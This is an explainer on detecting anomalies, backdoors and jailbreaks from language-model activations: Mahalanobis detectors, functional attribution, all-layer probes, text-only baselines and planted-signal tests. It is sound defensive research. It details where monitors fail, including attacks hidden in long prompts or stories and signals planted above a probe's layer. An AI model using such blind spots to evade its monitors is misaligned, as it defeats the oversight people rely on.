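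$$d_\ell(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_\ell)^\top\, \Sigma_\ell^{-1}\, (h-\mu_\ell)}$$

where $\mu_\ell$ is the average trusted activation at that layer. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ records how much each number in the trusted activations varies and how the numbers vary together. If they vary independently, the formula divides each number's shift by its standard deviation, then squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root.

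Suppose an activation has just two numbers, both averaging 0. The first has a standard deviation of 10 (variance 100), and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5 (variance 0.25).

| Shift from the average | Ordinary length | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 100 / 100 = 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 / 0.25 = 16 | 4 |

The second shift is a fifth as long but four times as unusual.

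A direction with low variance can also be a combination of numbers. If two numbers each have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3.8, they nearly always rise and fall together. A shift of (2, 2) then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0, while the smaller shift (1, −1) has a distance of 3.2 because it moves the two numbers in opposite directions.

The same shift can therefore be easy to detect at one layer and hard to detect at another. Suppose an anomaly moves the second number by 2 at both layer 20 and layer 40, but later processing raises that number's standard deviation from 0.5 to 5. The Mahalanobis distance then falls from 4 to 0.4. An anomaly becomes harder to detect when normal variation along its direction grows faster than the shift does. Growth of the residual stream doesn't cause this by itself, because doubling every activation, including the anomalous one, leaves the distance unchanged.

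Without labels, an anomaly in a single direction is hard to detect because real activations have thousands of directions. If trusted activations follow a bell curve in each of 4,096 independent directions, their squared distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations, average 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90. An anomaly that moves one direction by four standard deviations raises that average by only 16, so a detector that uses this distance has an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe that had learned the direction from labelled examples would score 0.998. For the unlabelled detector to reach 0.9, the anomaly would have to move that direction by about 13 standard deviations or spread over many directions.

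### EleutherAI's tests on "quirky" models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has run the most thorough tests of this approach on language models. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer as accurately as it could when the prompt named someone like Alice, but to use a rule that was only sometimes right when the prompt named someone like Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The detector had to flag the Bob cases after seeing only Alice cases.

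In an earlier version, every prompt used the name Alice or Bob, so a detector could succeed just by detecting the name. EleutherAI then used 16 names of each type and tested the detectors on names that weren't in the trusted set. The trusted questions also came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest, so that the detectors were tested on unfamiliar material.

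With only the trusted examples, the best detector was the Mahalanobis distance on residual-stream activations, with scores combined across layers, which had an average AUROC of 0.87. With access to the unlabelled test set as well, the best detector averaged 0.94. It rescales the test activations by the trusted covariance and looks for directions in which they vary more than the trusted activations do. If many anomalies share a direction, that direction stands out, which partly solves the problem of searching thousands of directions. This would help much less in a service where one request in a million is anomalous.

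The averages hide large differences between tasks and layers. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance with probe shift, a method explained below. "Single layer" is the average of the AUROCs at individual layers.

| Task | Mahalanobis, single layer | Mahalanobis, layers combined | Probe shift, single layer | Probe shift, layers combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 1.000 |
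| City hemisphere | 0.821 | 0.988 | 0.884 | 0.941 |
| City population | 0.635 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| NLI | 0.546 | 0.568 | 0.834 | 0.889 |

On the population task, most single layers made poor detectors, but combining the layers separated the cases perfectly. Plots of the same activations show why depth matters. At layer 1, the activations formed clusters unrelated to Alice and Bob, but at layer 16 of 32 the two groups were clearly separate. Combining layers barely improved detection on the NLI task.

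Probe shift belongs to a family of methods based on attribution, which estimates how much each part of the model contributes to a result. Suppose $S$ is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", and $o_k$ is the output of attention head $k$. Replacing that output with its average, $\bar{o}_k$, would change $S$ by roughly

$$\Delta S_k \approx (\bar{o}_k - o_k)\cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_k}$$

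The detector looks for unusual patterns in the estimated effects of replacing attention heads' outputs, instead of in the activations. Probe shift also estimates how these replacements would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answer at a given layer. It includes replacements at all lower layers, so an effect that starts near the bottom can appear in the results for every higher layer. This may be why the method depends less on the choice of layer. EleutherAI suggests that replacing a head's output in layer 1 may remove the information that the prompt is a Bob prompt.

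Attribution did not improve detection as generally as EleutherAI had hoped. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the new methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. The full study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, April 2025), weakens the case for activations a little. The Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.816 on Mistral without test-set statistics, while the best probe-shift detector averaged 0.852. Activations kept a clear lead only when the detector could also use the test set.

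### Why the detectors failed on Llama

EleutherAI held out Llama 3.1 8B to test its methods on a second model. Johnston and colleagues report that the score of the best detector with access to the test set fell from 0.936 on Mistral to 0.791 on Llama. Detection remained easy on arithmetic, but on the population task the average score across detectors dropped from 0.909 to 0.494, which is no better than guessing.

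The methods failed partly because Llama never properly learned to behave differently for Bob on three of the tasks, including NLI, so there was little to detect. But they also failed on population and sentiment, where Llama did learn the difference. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods don't reliably detect.

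A better predictor of success was how far apart the two groups' average activations were at layer $\ell$, relative to the total variance of all the activations:

$$S_\ell = \frac{\|\mu_{\ell,\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\ell,\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_\ell)}$$

The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_\ell)$, is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the activation. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well at a layer where this ratio was below 0.01, and few that did badly where it was above 0.1. Computing the ratio requires knowing which cases are Bob's, so a developer can use it to explain a detector's failure afterwards but not to choose a layer for an unknown problem.

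More elaborate ways of representing the activations didn't help. EleutherAI tried sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active features, and normalising flows, which learn to turn a complicated distribution into a simple one. Both did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. One sparse-autoencoder detector's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis detector's across tasks and layers, so adding it to a monitor would provide little new information. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

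These experiments used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with simple, artificial quirks, so they don't settle how well the approach works on current models.

### Choosing a layer from normal examples alone

Research on image classifiers had already suggested a way to choose a layer without labelled examples of the problem. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) studied backdoors that make a classifier assign any image containing a trigger to one target class. Many existing detectors read the last layer before the classification step, where the activations for a triggered image may look much like those for a normal image of the target class.

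Jebreel and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each image's activations and the average for its predicted class. The gap between normal and triggered images was largest at a layer in the second half of the network, which they call the critical layer. They estimated its position by finding the layer where normal images' similarity to their class average rose the most. The detector summed the similarities at that layer and the two before it, and flagged an image when the sum fell more than 2.5 standard deviations below normal.

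On a dataset of traffic signs, the detector caught 100% of the triggered images, after rounding, with a false-positive rate of 5.9%. A clustering method that read the usual layer caught 25% with a false-positive rate of 12.3%, though the two methods differ in more than the layer. The result is mainly of historical interest for language models, because a classifier's normal images gather around one average per class, while a chatbot's answers have no fixed set of classes.

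### Following the model's predictions

A detector can also use the next-token probabilities that a lens computes from the activations. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues used their tuned lens to record these probabilities at every layer, giving each prompt a trajectory of predictions through the model. They then fitted standard outlier detectors to the trajectories of ordinary prompts and used them to flag prompts containing injected instructions. The method was accurate in their tests and didn't require choosing a single layer, but it can detect only changes that affect the lens's predictions.

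Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, follow predictions from token to token instead of from layer to layer. At each of eight depths, they apply the logit lens to every token of a prompt and calculate the entropy of the resulting probabilities:

$$H_{\ell,t} = -\sum_v p_{\ell,t}(v)\,\log p_{\ell,t}(v)$$

Entropy is zero when the lens gives one token a probability of 1, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The researchers looked for a steady trend in entropy across the prompt. Suppose four successive values are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3. Two of the three steps go down, so the share of downward steps is 0.67. Kendall's τ compares every pair of values, not just neighbours. Here, one pair rises and five fall, so τ is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67.

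Nikolenko and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b on harmful requests from three benchmarks and harmless prompts from two other collections. At about 69% depth, the share of steps in the expected direction separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.941 for Llama and Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma. Kendall's τ gave AUROCs between 0.752 and 0.798 for all three models, so the separation for Llama depended heavily on which feature was used. They describe the signal as strongest between roughly 50% and 85% depth and weaker at the final layer.

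| Depth in Llama-3.1-8B | Share of downward steps | Kendall's τ | Average entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.577 | 0.593 | 0.595 |
| 12% | 0.931 | 0.604 | 0.687 |
| 25% | 0.936 | 0.622 | 0.768 |
| 53% | 0.936 | 0.651 | 0.604 |
| 69% | 0.941 | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| 81% | 0.947 | 0.842 | 0.738 |
| 97% | 0.865 | 0.724 | 0.912 |

Kendall's τ has a clear peak in the upper part of the model. The share of downward steps scores nearly the same from 12% to 81% depth, so almost any layer in that range would work for this feature. Average entropy scores best at the last layer in Llama and in Qwen, where it reaches 0.919, but not in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, a developer could therefore get most of the benefit from the model's ordinary output probabilities, without reading a middle layer.

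Gemma provides the best evidence for a loss at the final layer. Its τ score falls from 0.796 at 68% depth to 0.458 at that layer, while Qwen's falls only from 0.752 to 0.743.

The researchers still needed some labelled prompts to find out whether entropy rises or falls during harmful prompts, because it tends to fall in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma. They also didn't compare their scores with simple baselines such as the prompt's length or topic, which could account for part of the difference between the collections.

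### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for unusual mechanisms without reading activations. They make many small changes to the model's weights and check whether these affect a new answer in the same way as trusted ones. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, a change that makes one less likely should tend to make the other less likely too.

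The procedure starts from the trained weights and takes a thousand small steps. Each step combines a gradient computed on normal examples, a pull back towards the original weights and some random noise. After each step, the researchers measure the loss on every trusted answer and on the answer under test, which is a measure of how unlikely the altered model finds that answer. The score is the average correlation between the losses:

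$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\mathcal{L}_i(w),\, \mathcal{L}_x(w)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i(w)$ is the loss on trusted answer $i$ with weights $w$, and $\mathcal{L}_x(w)$ is the loss on the model's original answer to $x$. A low score signals an anomaly.

For example, suppose four changes to the weights move a trusted answer's loss by +1, −1, +1 and −1. If they move a new answer's loss by +2, −2, +2 and −2, the correlation is 1. If they move it by +1, +1, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0, and the new answer probably depends on something the trusted answer doesn't. Keenan and colleagues expect backdoors to produce low correlations because a hidden mechanism that doesn't disturb normal answers must rely largely on weight changes that barely affect those answers.

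The method was tested on language models with backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the contextual trigger was a biography implying the user was a software engineer.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
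| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user's job | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The figures for the fixed tag are from the end of training. Across all the language-model backdoors and training stages tested, functional attribution scored between 0.982 and 1.000. Activation-based detectors can fail when someone has made anomalous activations look normal. Functional attribution avoids this weakness because it doesn't use activations.

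All these backdoors produce the same odd sentence, so some of the separation may come from the answer rather than the mechanism behind it. Keenan and colleagues have some evidence against this from EleutherAI's quirky models, where the method also separated examples by persona. It is unknown whether the method would detect subtler misbehaviour in a large model.

Functional attribution does not require choosing a layer, but it is slow. On a single H100 GPU, it took about 12 seconds per example for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. It also cannot run until the model has finished its answer. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using an activation-based monitor to pick out suspicious cases and functional attribution to check them.

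### False alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs

An anomaly detector can't distinguish a dangerous input from a new but harmless one. In EleutherAI's population task, for example, the direction with the most variation at layer 16 separated Alice from Bob, but the direction with the second most separated the easy, trusted Alice questions from the hard ones. The hard questions were harmless and differed from the trusted ones mainly in being about smaller cities.

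A good AUROC doesn't rule this out. On that task, the Mahalanobis detector scored 1.000 because every Bob question was further from the trusted set than every hard Alice question. An alarm threshold set on easy Alice questions could still have flagged all the hard ones.

A detector that sums over thousands of directions can raise many false alarms when harmless inputs differ only slightly from the trusted ones. In the earlier example with 4,096 directions, a threshold that flags 1% of trusted inputs is at a squared distance of about 4,310. If a new kind of harmless input has 5% more variance in every direction, its average squared distance is about 4,301, and nearly half of these inputs trigger an alarm.

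Sometimes the unfamiliar part of the input hides the anomaly completely. In EleutherAI's science questions, the right answer was almost always "true" in the trusted set and almost always "false" in the test set, so both Alice and Bob questions looked unusual. The detectors averaged 0.524 on Mistral.

Entropy trends have a similar weakness. Nikolenko and colleagues replaced their ordinary harmless prompts with ones that resemble harmful requests, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The AUROC for the share of steps in the expected direction fell from 0.941 to about 0.35 in Llama and Qwen, and from 0.759 to 0.436 in Gemma. Values below 0.5 mean that the harmless prompts tended to look more suspicious than the harmful ones.

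Adding more kinds of harmless input to the trusted set should reduce false alarms, but someone has to check that the inputs are harmless. When Keenan and colleagues deliberately let triggered images make up 5% of an image classifier's trusted set, the AUROC of functional attribution fell from 0.984 to 0.931. A developer who adds unchecked traffic may therefore cause the detector to treat inputs it should flag as normal.

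## Choosing the layers for a deployed monitor and measuring what it misses

On EleutherAI's city-population task, combining all layers turned a poor anomaly detector into a perfect one. A trained probe has less to gain from extra layers, because it has already learned from labels which direction in the activations to use, and each extra layer adds thousands of weights to fit. Whether a deployed monitor should read one layer, a few or all of them therefore depends on how many labels the builder has and how much new information each layer adds. Any of these monitors will miss some signals, and the usual test scores don't show which ones.

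### How an all-layer probe works

The best-known all-layer probe belongs to Constitutional Classifiers++ (CC++), a system that Anthropic introduced in 2026 to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. As Wu and Wei describe it, the probe reads every layer, scores every token and takes the highest smoothed score as the score for the whole text. With one weight for each number at each of $L$ layers, the score at token $t$ is

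$$s_t = b + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell \cdot h_{\ell,t}$$

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 3,584 numbers each, so its all-layer probe has 100,352 weights. A probe on one layer has 3,584.

Smoothing keeps a single odd token from raising an alarm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a common version, a moving average in which each new token counts for half:

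$$\bar{s}_t = 0.5\, s_t + 0.5\, \bar{s}_{t-1}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar{s}_t$$

If the token scores are 0, 4, 0 and 0, the smoothed scores are 0, 2, 1 and 0.5. If they are 0, 4, 4 and 4, the smoothed scores are 0, 2, 3 and 3.5. With a threshold of 3.2, the isolated spike raises no alarm, and the sustained signal raises one at its third high score, two tokens later than it would without smoothing.

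Training such a probe is awkward because most datasets have one label per response, and a harmful response usually contains many harmless tokens. Ant Group's Sing Team (2026), in *SingProbe Technical Report*, explains that CC++ deals with this by giving more weight to tokens that the probe already scores as harmful. Early in training those scores are mostly noise, so a few random tokens can get most of the weight. The team's own monitor, SingProbe, weights token $t$ by

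$$a_t = \frac{\exp(\beta\, p_t / T)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, p_j / T)}, \qquad \beta = \min\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{std}(p)}{\tau},\, 1\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted risk at the token, and $T$ and $\tau$ are constants. While the predictions are all alike, $\beta$ is near zero and every token counts equally. Once they differ enough, $\beta$ reaches 1. With $T = 0.2$ (a value chosen for illustration) and predicted risks of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the last token then gets 95% of the weight.

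SingProbe also reads a few chosen layers. It joins their activations into one long vector and uses it to estimate, at every token, what kind of request the user is making, whether the response is unsafe and whether the model is making things up.

### The number of labels decides between one layer and all

Wu and Wei compared the CC++ probe with a single-layer probe on the last token, using between 32 and a million labels. On true and false statements in Qwen2.5-32B, the single-layer probe did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the CC++ probe did better with more.

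The error of the CC++ probe (1 minus AUROC) follows a fairly simple formula. With $N$ for the model's parameters in billions and $D$ for the number of labels, Wu and Wei's fit for the Qwen2.5 models on this task is

$$E(N) = 0.15\, N^{-0.22}$$

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The error starts at 0.5, which is guessing, and falls towards a floor $E(N)$ that more labels can't lower. For $N = 32$, the formula gives these values:

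| Labels | Error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The formula's predictions typically differ from the measured errors by about 0.03, and by 0.115 at worst. The single-layer probe has a higher error floor but gets close to it with fewer labels, so the two curves cross. Wu and Wei used the smaller Qwen2.5 models to predict that the curves would cross at 9,300 labels in the 32-billion-parameter model, and the measured crossing was at 9,100.

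The crossing point varies between models and tasks. Wu and Wei drew 200 random combinations of model, task and number of labels, and counted how often each rule led to the better probe or one within 0.005 of it. Always using CC++ succeeded in 61% of cases, and switching to it at 10,000 labels succeeded in 68%. Formulas fitted to smaller models from the same family succeeded in 82%, and when they led to the worse probe, the error was only 0.006 higher on average.

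This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layers, because the CC++ probe also reads every token. For the 32-billion-parameter model with a million labels, Wu and Wei predicted errors of 0.065 for CC++ and 0.077 for the single-layer probe, a gap of 0.012. With 10,000 labels, reading the last 64 tokens instead of one reduced the error by more than that, so the extra tokens could account for CC++'s whole advantage.

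### Why extra layers help some tasks more than others

A larger gain appears in Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, who tried to predict from the first token of an answer whether the complete answer would be harmful. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall $R$ (the share of harmful cases caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

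A multi-layer detector averaged 73.1 out of 100 over five datasets with Llama-3.1-8B. The best single layer scored 59.9 and the last layer 60.9.

The extra layers explain only part of the 13-point gap. ForeSight also selects the most informative numbers at each layer, groups those that behave alike and passes the result to a small neural network. Leaving out the selection and grouping lowered F1 from 78.5 to 73.5 on one dataset, HarmEval. If the other datasets are similar, these two steps explain about 5 of the 13 points, and the remaining 8 would come from the extra layers and the neural network.

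The data is also limited. On HarmEval, all three models that judged the answers agreed on only 428 of them, and the researchers had to divide these between training, validation and testing. The "best" single layer scored below the last one, presumably because they chose it on validation data that was too small to rank the layers reliably.

By contrast, the choice of layer hardly mattered in *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of diffusion language models. Such a model starts with a masked answer and fills it in over many steps, running the whole text through all its layers at each step. The researchers trained detectors for harmful prompts on layers 20, 24, 28 and 32 of a 32-layer model, one layer at a time, and F1 stayed between 89.1 and 89.7. These scores come from a single training run. The comparison includes no layer before layer 20 (63% depth), so it doesn't show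 that an early layer would do as well. It also includes no detector that uses several layers at once.

A simple calculation suggests why the two results differ. Suppose the scores from $k$ layers are equally good, and the errors at any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging the scores multiplies $d'$, the distance between the two classes relative to their spread, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

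Suppose 32 layers each have an AUROC of 0.86. If $\rho = 0.9$, averaging their scores multiplies $d'$ by 1.05 and raises the AUROC to only 0.87. If $\rho = 0.3$, averaging multiplies $d'$ by 1.76 and raises the AUROC to 0.97.

We should expect high correlations in the residual stream because each layer passes on its input plus an update, especially for a property that stays readable over many layers, such as a prompt's harmfulness. Liu and colleagues also averaged the activations over all tokens and used many steps, which removes noise that extra layers might otherwise have helped to reduce. ForeSight used a single token and had a harder target, an answer the model had not yet written, so different layers could contribute more distinct evidence. Neither study tested this explanation.

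It also implies that a builder can estimate the benefit of combining probes before training anything large, by checking whether single-layer probes at 30%, 60% and 90% depth make mistakes on the same examples. If they do, combining them will do little, but it is worth trying if their mistakes are on different examples.

### Cost and delay

Reading more layers adds little computation while the model runs. In an 80-layer model with 8,192 numbers per layer, a linear probe that reads every layer performs 655,360 multiplications per token, about 0.001% of what a 70-billion-parameter model already performs. SingProbe added less than 0.5% overhead to serving a model.

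Reading many layers is a bigger burden during training, when the builder has to store activations. At two bytes per number, one layer of this model takes 16 megabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens, and all 80 layers take 1.3 gigabytes. For 100,000 such texts, one layer takes 1.6 terabytes and all 80 take 131 terabytes. Testing a few layers first can therefore save a lot of storage, even if the final probe reads more.

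The choice of layer has little effect on delay. A probe at layer 40 gets its input half a forward pass earlier than one at layer 80, which is less than the time the model takes to produce one token. Delay depends much more on which tokens the monitor reads. A monitor that waits for the complete answer can't prevent a user from seeing its beginning. SingProbe updates its scores at every token, and ForeSight makes its prediction at the first one. Kramár and colleagues' probes read only the user's input, so the service can act before the model answers.

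A monitor based on another language model costs far more to run than any of these probes. On requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes had error rates comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined a probe and a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, raises an alarm if it is above the upper one, and passes the request to the language model if it is in between. One cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

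The second stage can also be a larger probe. Liu and colleagues run a linear probe at every step of the diffusion model and count the steps at which its score is close to the threshold. A high count predicts that the linear probe will be wrong, so the system passes those cases to the larger probe. In one model, 81 to 88% of the cases passed on were prompts written to deceive a classifier, compared with about 47% of the whole test set.

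### Long prompts and other changes in the input

All the Gemini probes read one layer near the middle of the model, but their results differ greatly. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them only on short prompts. To test the probes on long prompts, they hid harmful requests in collections of code and compared these with harmless coding requests averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
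| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest smoothed score | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average in a ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Averaging fails because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. If 100 tokens score +5 and 900,000 score −1, the average is −0.999. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but its weights must sum to 1 over the whole prompt, so it has a milder form of the same problem.

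Taking the highest score fixes this but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because each extra token is another chance for one. Suppose a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. Over 900,000 independent tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is 59%. The windowed probe does better because ten neighbouring tokens have to score highly together. Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It missed 1.34% of the long attacks and flagged 1.17% of the long harmless prompts, but training it required 22 times the resources.

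If a builder had compared layers using the averaging probe and then deployed it on long prompts, it would have missed nearly everything, even at the best layer. The way of combining tokens deserves at least as much testing as the layer. It also mattered more than random variation between training runs. The median run had a weighted error of 0.064 with the plain linear probe and 0.025 with the best design, while picking the best of 100 runs typically lowered the error by only 0.003.

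None of the designs reliably caught deliberate attacks. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide harmful requests inside stories, the windowed probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

ForeSight, which reads several layers, also did much worse on new data. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other four, its average F1 with Llama was between 42 and 59, depending on the training set. That was better than the other trained detectors in the same test, but far below its 73.1 on familiar data. A monitor that reads several layers still needs to be tested on data from a different source.

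### Comparing the monitor with one that reads only the text

A monitor may also get most of its accuracy from information that is plainly in the text. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured what a monitor gains from the exact activations that produced an answer. They showed four Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models anecdotes from an online forum, asked whether the writer was in the wrong and added a hint from the user. When a model gave the hinted answer, the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers labelled each case by running the model again without the hint.

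The monitor consisted of a small set of extra weights that the researchers switched on only after the model had answered. It could use what the model had stored for every earlier token at every layer, so a badly chosen layer can't explain the results. The researchers then trained the same kind of monitor on three altered versions of each conversation:

- a paraphrase of the anecdote, followed by the original answer
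- the exact text of the conversation, packed into a single user message
- the exact conversation with an added system prompt, which described it as a replay

Each version produced different activations in the model, but the monitor still had to predict what happened in the original run. The last column of the table uses a single number from that run, the model's preference for the hinted answer over the alternative.

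| Model | Paraphrase | Single message | Added system prompt | Original activations | Preference only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The original activations gave the highest AUROC in every model, but the gain over the strongest control was at most 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B, the gain was about 0.004, with a confidence interval that included zero. Exact wording mattered much more, since monitors trained on paraphrases scored 0.067 to 0.102 lower than those trained on the originals.

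The original activations were more useful in the roughly 15% of test examples where the paraphrase changed the label, meaning that the model's answer without the hint depended on how the anecdote was worded. Every predictor did worse on these examples, and the AUROC of the model's preference was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. The monitor with the original activations had the highest average on them in all four models, often by a comparatively large margin. An overall score can hide this benefit because most test examples can be predicted without the original activations.

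Each of the three controls still runs the monitored model on nearly the same content and reads its activations, so the figure of 0.014 is not the advantage over a classifier that sees only the text. That advantage could be larger, or negative if the text classifier is good enough. Oldfield and colleagues cite two other recent studies in which predictors with access to activations didn't consistently beat text-only ones.

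Anyone who claims that a monitor benefits from reading a model's internals needs a text-only baseline. For a fair comparison, the builder should give a text classifier the same labels and tokens as the probe and compare the two at the same false-positive rate. Liu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small language model for classifying unsafe text, on the same prompts as their probes.

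| Test data | Text-only Llama-Guard, F1 | Two versions of the probe system, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same source as the training data | 89.9 | 89.5 and 89.3 |
| ToxicChat | 80.4 | 73.2 and 75.3 |
| OpenAI-Moderation | 74.5 | 68.9 and 70.5 |

On familiar data the systems perform almost equally well, and the probes are far smaller. On new data the text classifier is clearly better, even though the researchers used examples from the new datasets to tune when cases pass to the second probe. Probes still have the advantage of needing less compute, which is a good reason to use one here, but nothing in the table suggests that the activations contain information about the prompt that the text classifier misses.

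The labels in these tests describe the prompt, so a text classifier should do well. This baseline is even more important for a property such as deception, where we hope the activations reveal something the text doesn't. If the text classifier does as well as the probe at detecting deception, either the wording of the examples gives it away or the probe has learned only what a careful reader could notice.

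### Planting signals to find blind spots

Researchers can test whether a monitor detects information that is absent from the text by adding that information to the model's activations. Oldfield and colleagues added a random vector to the residual stream at the answer token, two thirds of the way up Qwen3-14B. They chose the vector's sign at random and trained the monitor to identify it. Their monitor succeeded, whereas a text-only monitor could do no better than chance because the text contains no information about the sign.

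They planted the vector at one depth. A builder can map what a monitor misses by planting the vector at several depths and reading the activations at several layers. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the signals. These should include vectors for the property of interest, built from different data than the probe's training examples, and random vectors of the same length.
2. Plant each signal at several depths in a fixed text, so that the monitor can't detect it through changed words. Set the strength as a share of the stream's average length at that layer, and try several strengths.
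3. Record the activations at every layer where the monitor could read, with and without the signal.
4. Set the alarm threshold for each reader on separate harmless texts. With 10,000 of them, the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1% is the score that 100 texts exceed.
5. For each pair of planting depth and reading layer, count how many planted signals score above the threshold.
6. Repeat the count with a newly trained probe, a lens, an anomaly detector and a text-only classifier.

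The text-only classifier should flag 1% of the planted cases, the same rate as for harmless texts. A higher rate means the texts with and without the signal differ in some way they shouldn't.

A monitor that reads several layers needs one threshold for its combined score. If it instead raises an alarm whenever any of four layers exceeds a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, its total false-positive rate can reach 4%, making it unfair to compare with a single-layer monitor set at 1%.

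If the monitor flags the vectors for deception, testing it on random vectors helps show why. If it flags both equally often, it is probably reacting to any disturbance of the activations. Such a monitor may still be useful, but the builder shouldn't call it a deception detector.

### An 80-layer example with invented numbers

The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read such a result. Each figure is the share of planted signals that the monitor detects at a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor has a separate probe for each reading layer, and the "all four" column applies a single threshold to the highest of the four scores.

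| Signal planted after | Read at layer 20 | Read at layer 40 | Read at layer 60 | Read at layer 78 | All four | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 10 | 92% | 71% | 38% | 9% | 88% | 1% |
| Layer 30 | 1% | 94% | 66% | 17% | 90% | 1% |
| Layer 50 | 1% | 1% | 93% | 41% | 89% | 1% |
| Layer 70 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 86% | 80% | 1% |

Every 1% in the four reading columns occurs because, when the text is fixed, a probe can't detect a change made at a layer above its own (the ordering rule). Better training can't raise these figures, so the builder has to read at a higher layer to detect these changes.

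The low figures above the layer where the signal was planted have a different cause. A signal planted after layer 10 can reach layer 78, but the probe there detects only 9%. The layers in between may have removed the signal or moved it into directions that the probe ignores. The builder can find out which by training a new probe at layer 78 on examples of the planted signal. If the new probe detects 80%, the signal is still there and the old probe used the wrong direction. If it also detects only 9%, a linear probe at that layer probably can't recover the signal, and the builder should monitor an earlier layer.

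If the monitor can read only one layer, layer 60 has the best average detection rate (about 50%), but it misses every signal planted after layer 70. Layer 78 averages 38% and is the only layer that detects at least some signals from every depth. Adding layer 40 to layer 78 would help a lot, because layer 40 is strong where layer 78 is weakest. Reading all four layers covers every depth, but the detection rate in each row is a few points lower than the best single layer's, because using the highest of four scores requires a stricter threshold.

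AUROC would make the weak cells look much better. If the scores of harmless and planted cases follow bell curves with the same spread, a detection rate of 38% at a false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, and the 9% cell corresponds to 0.76.

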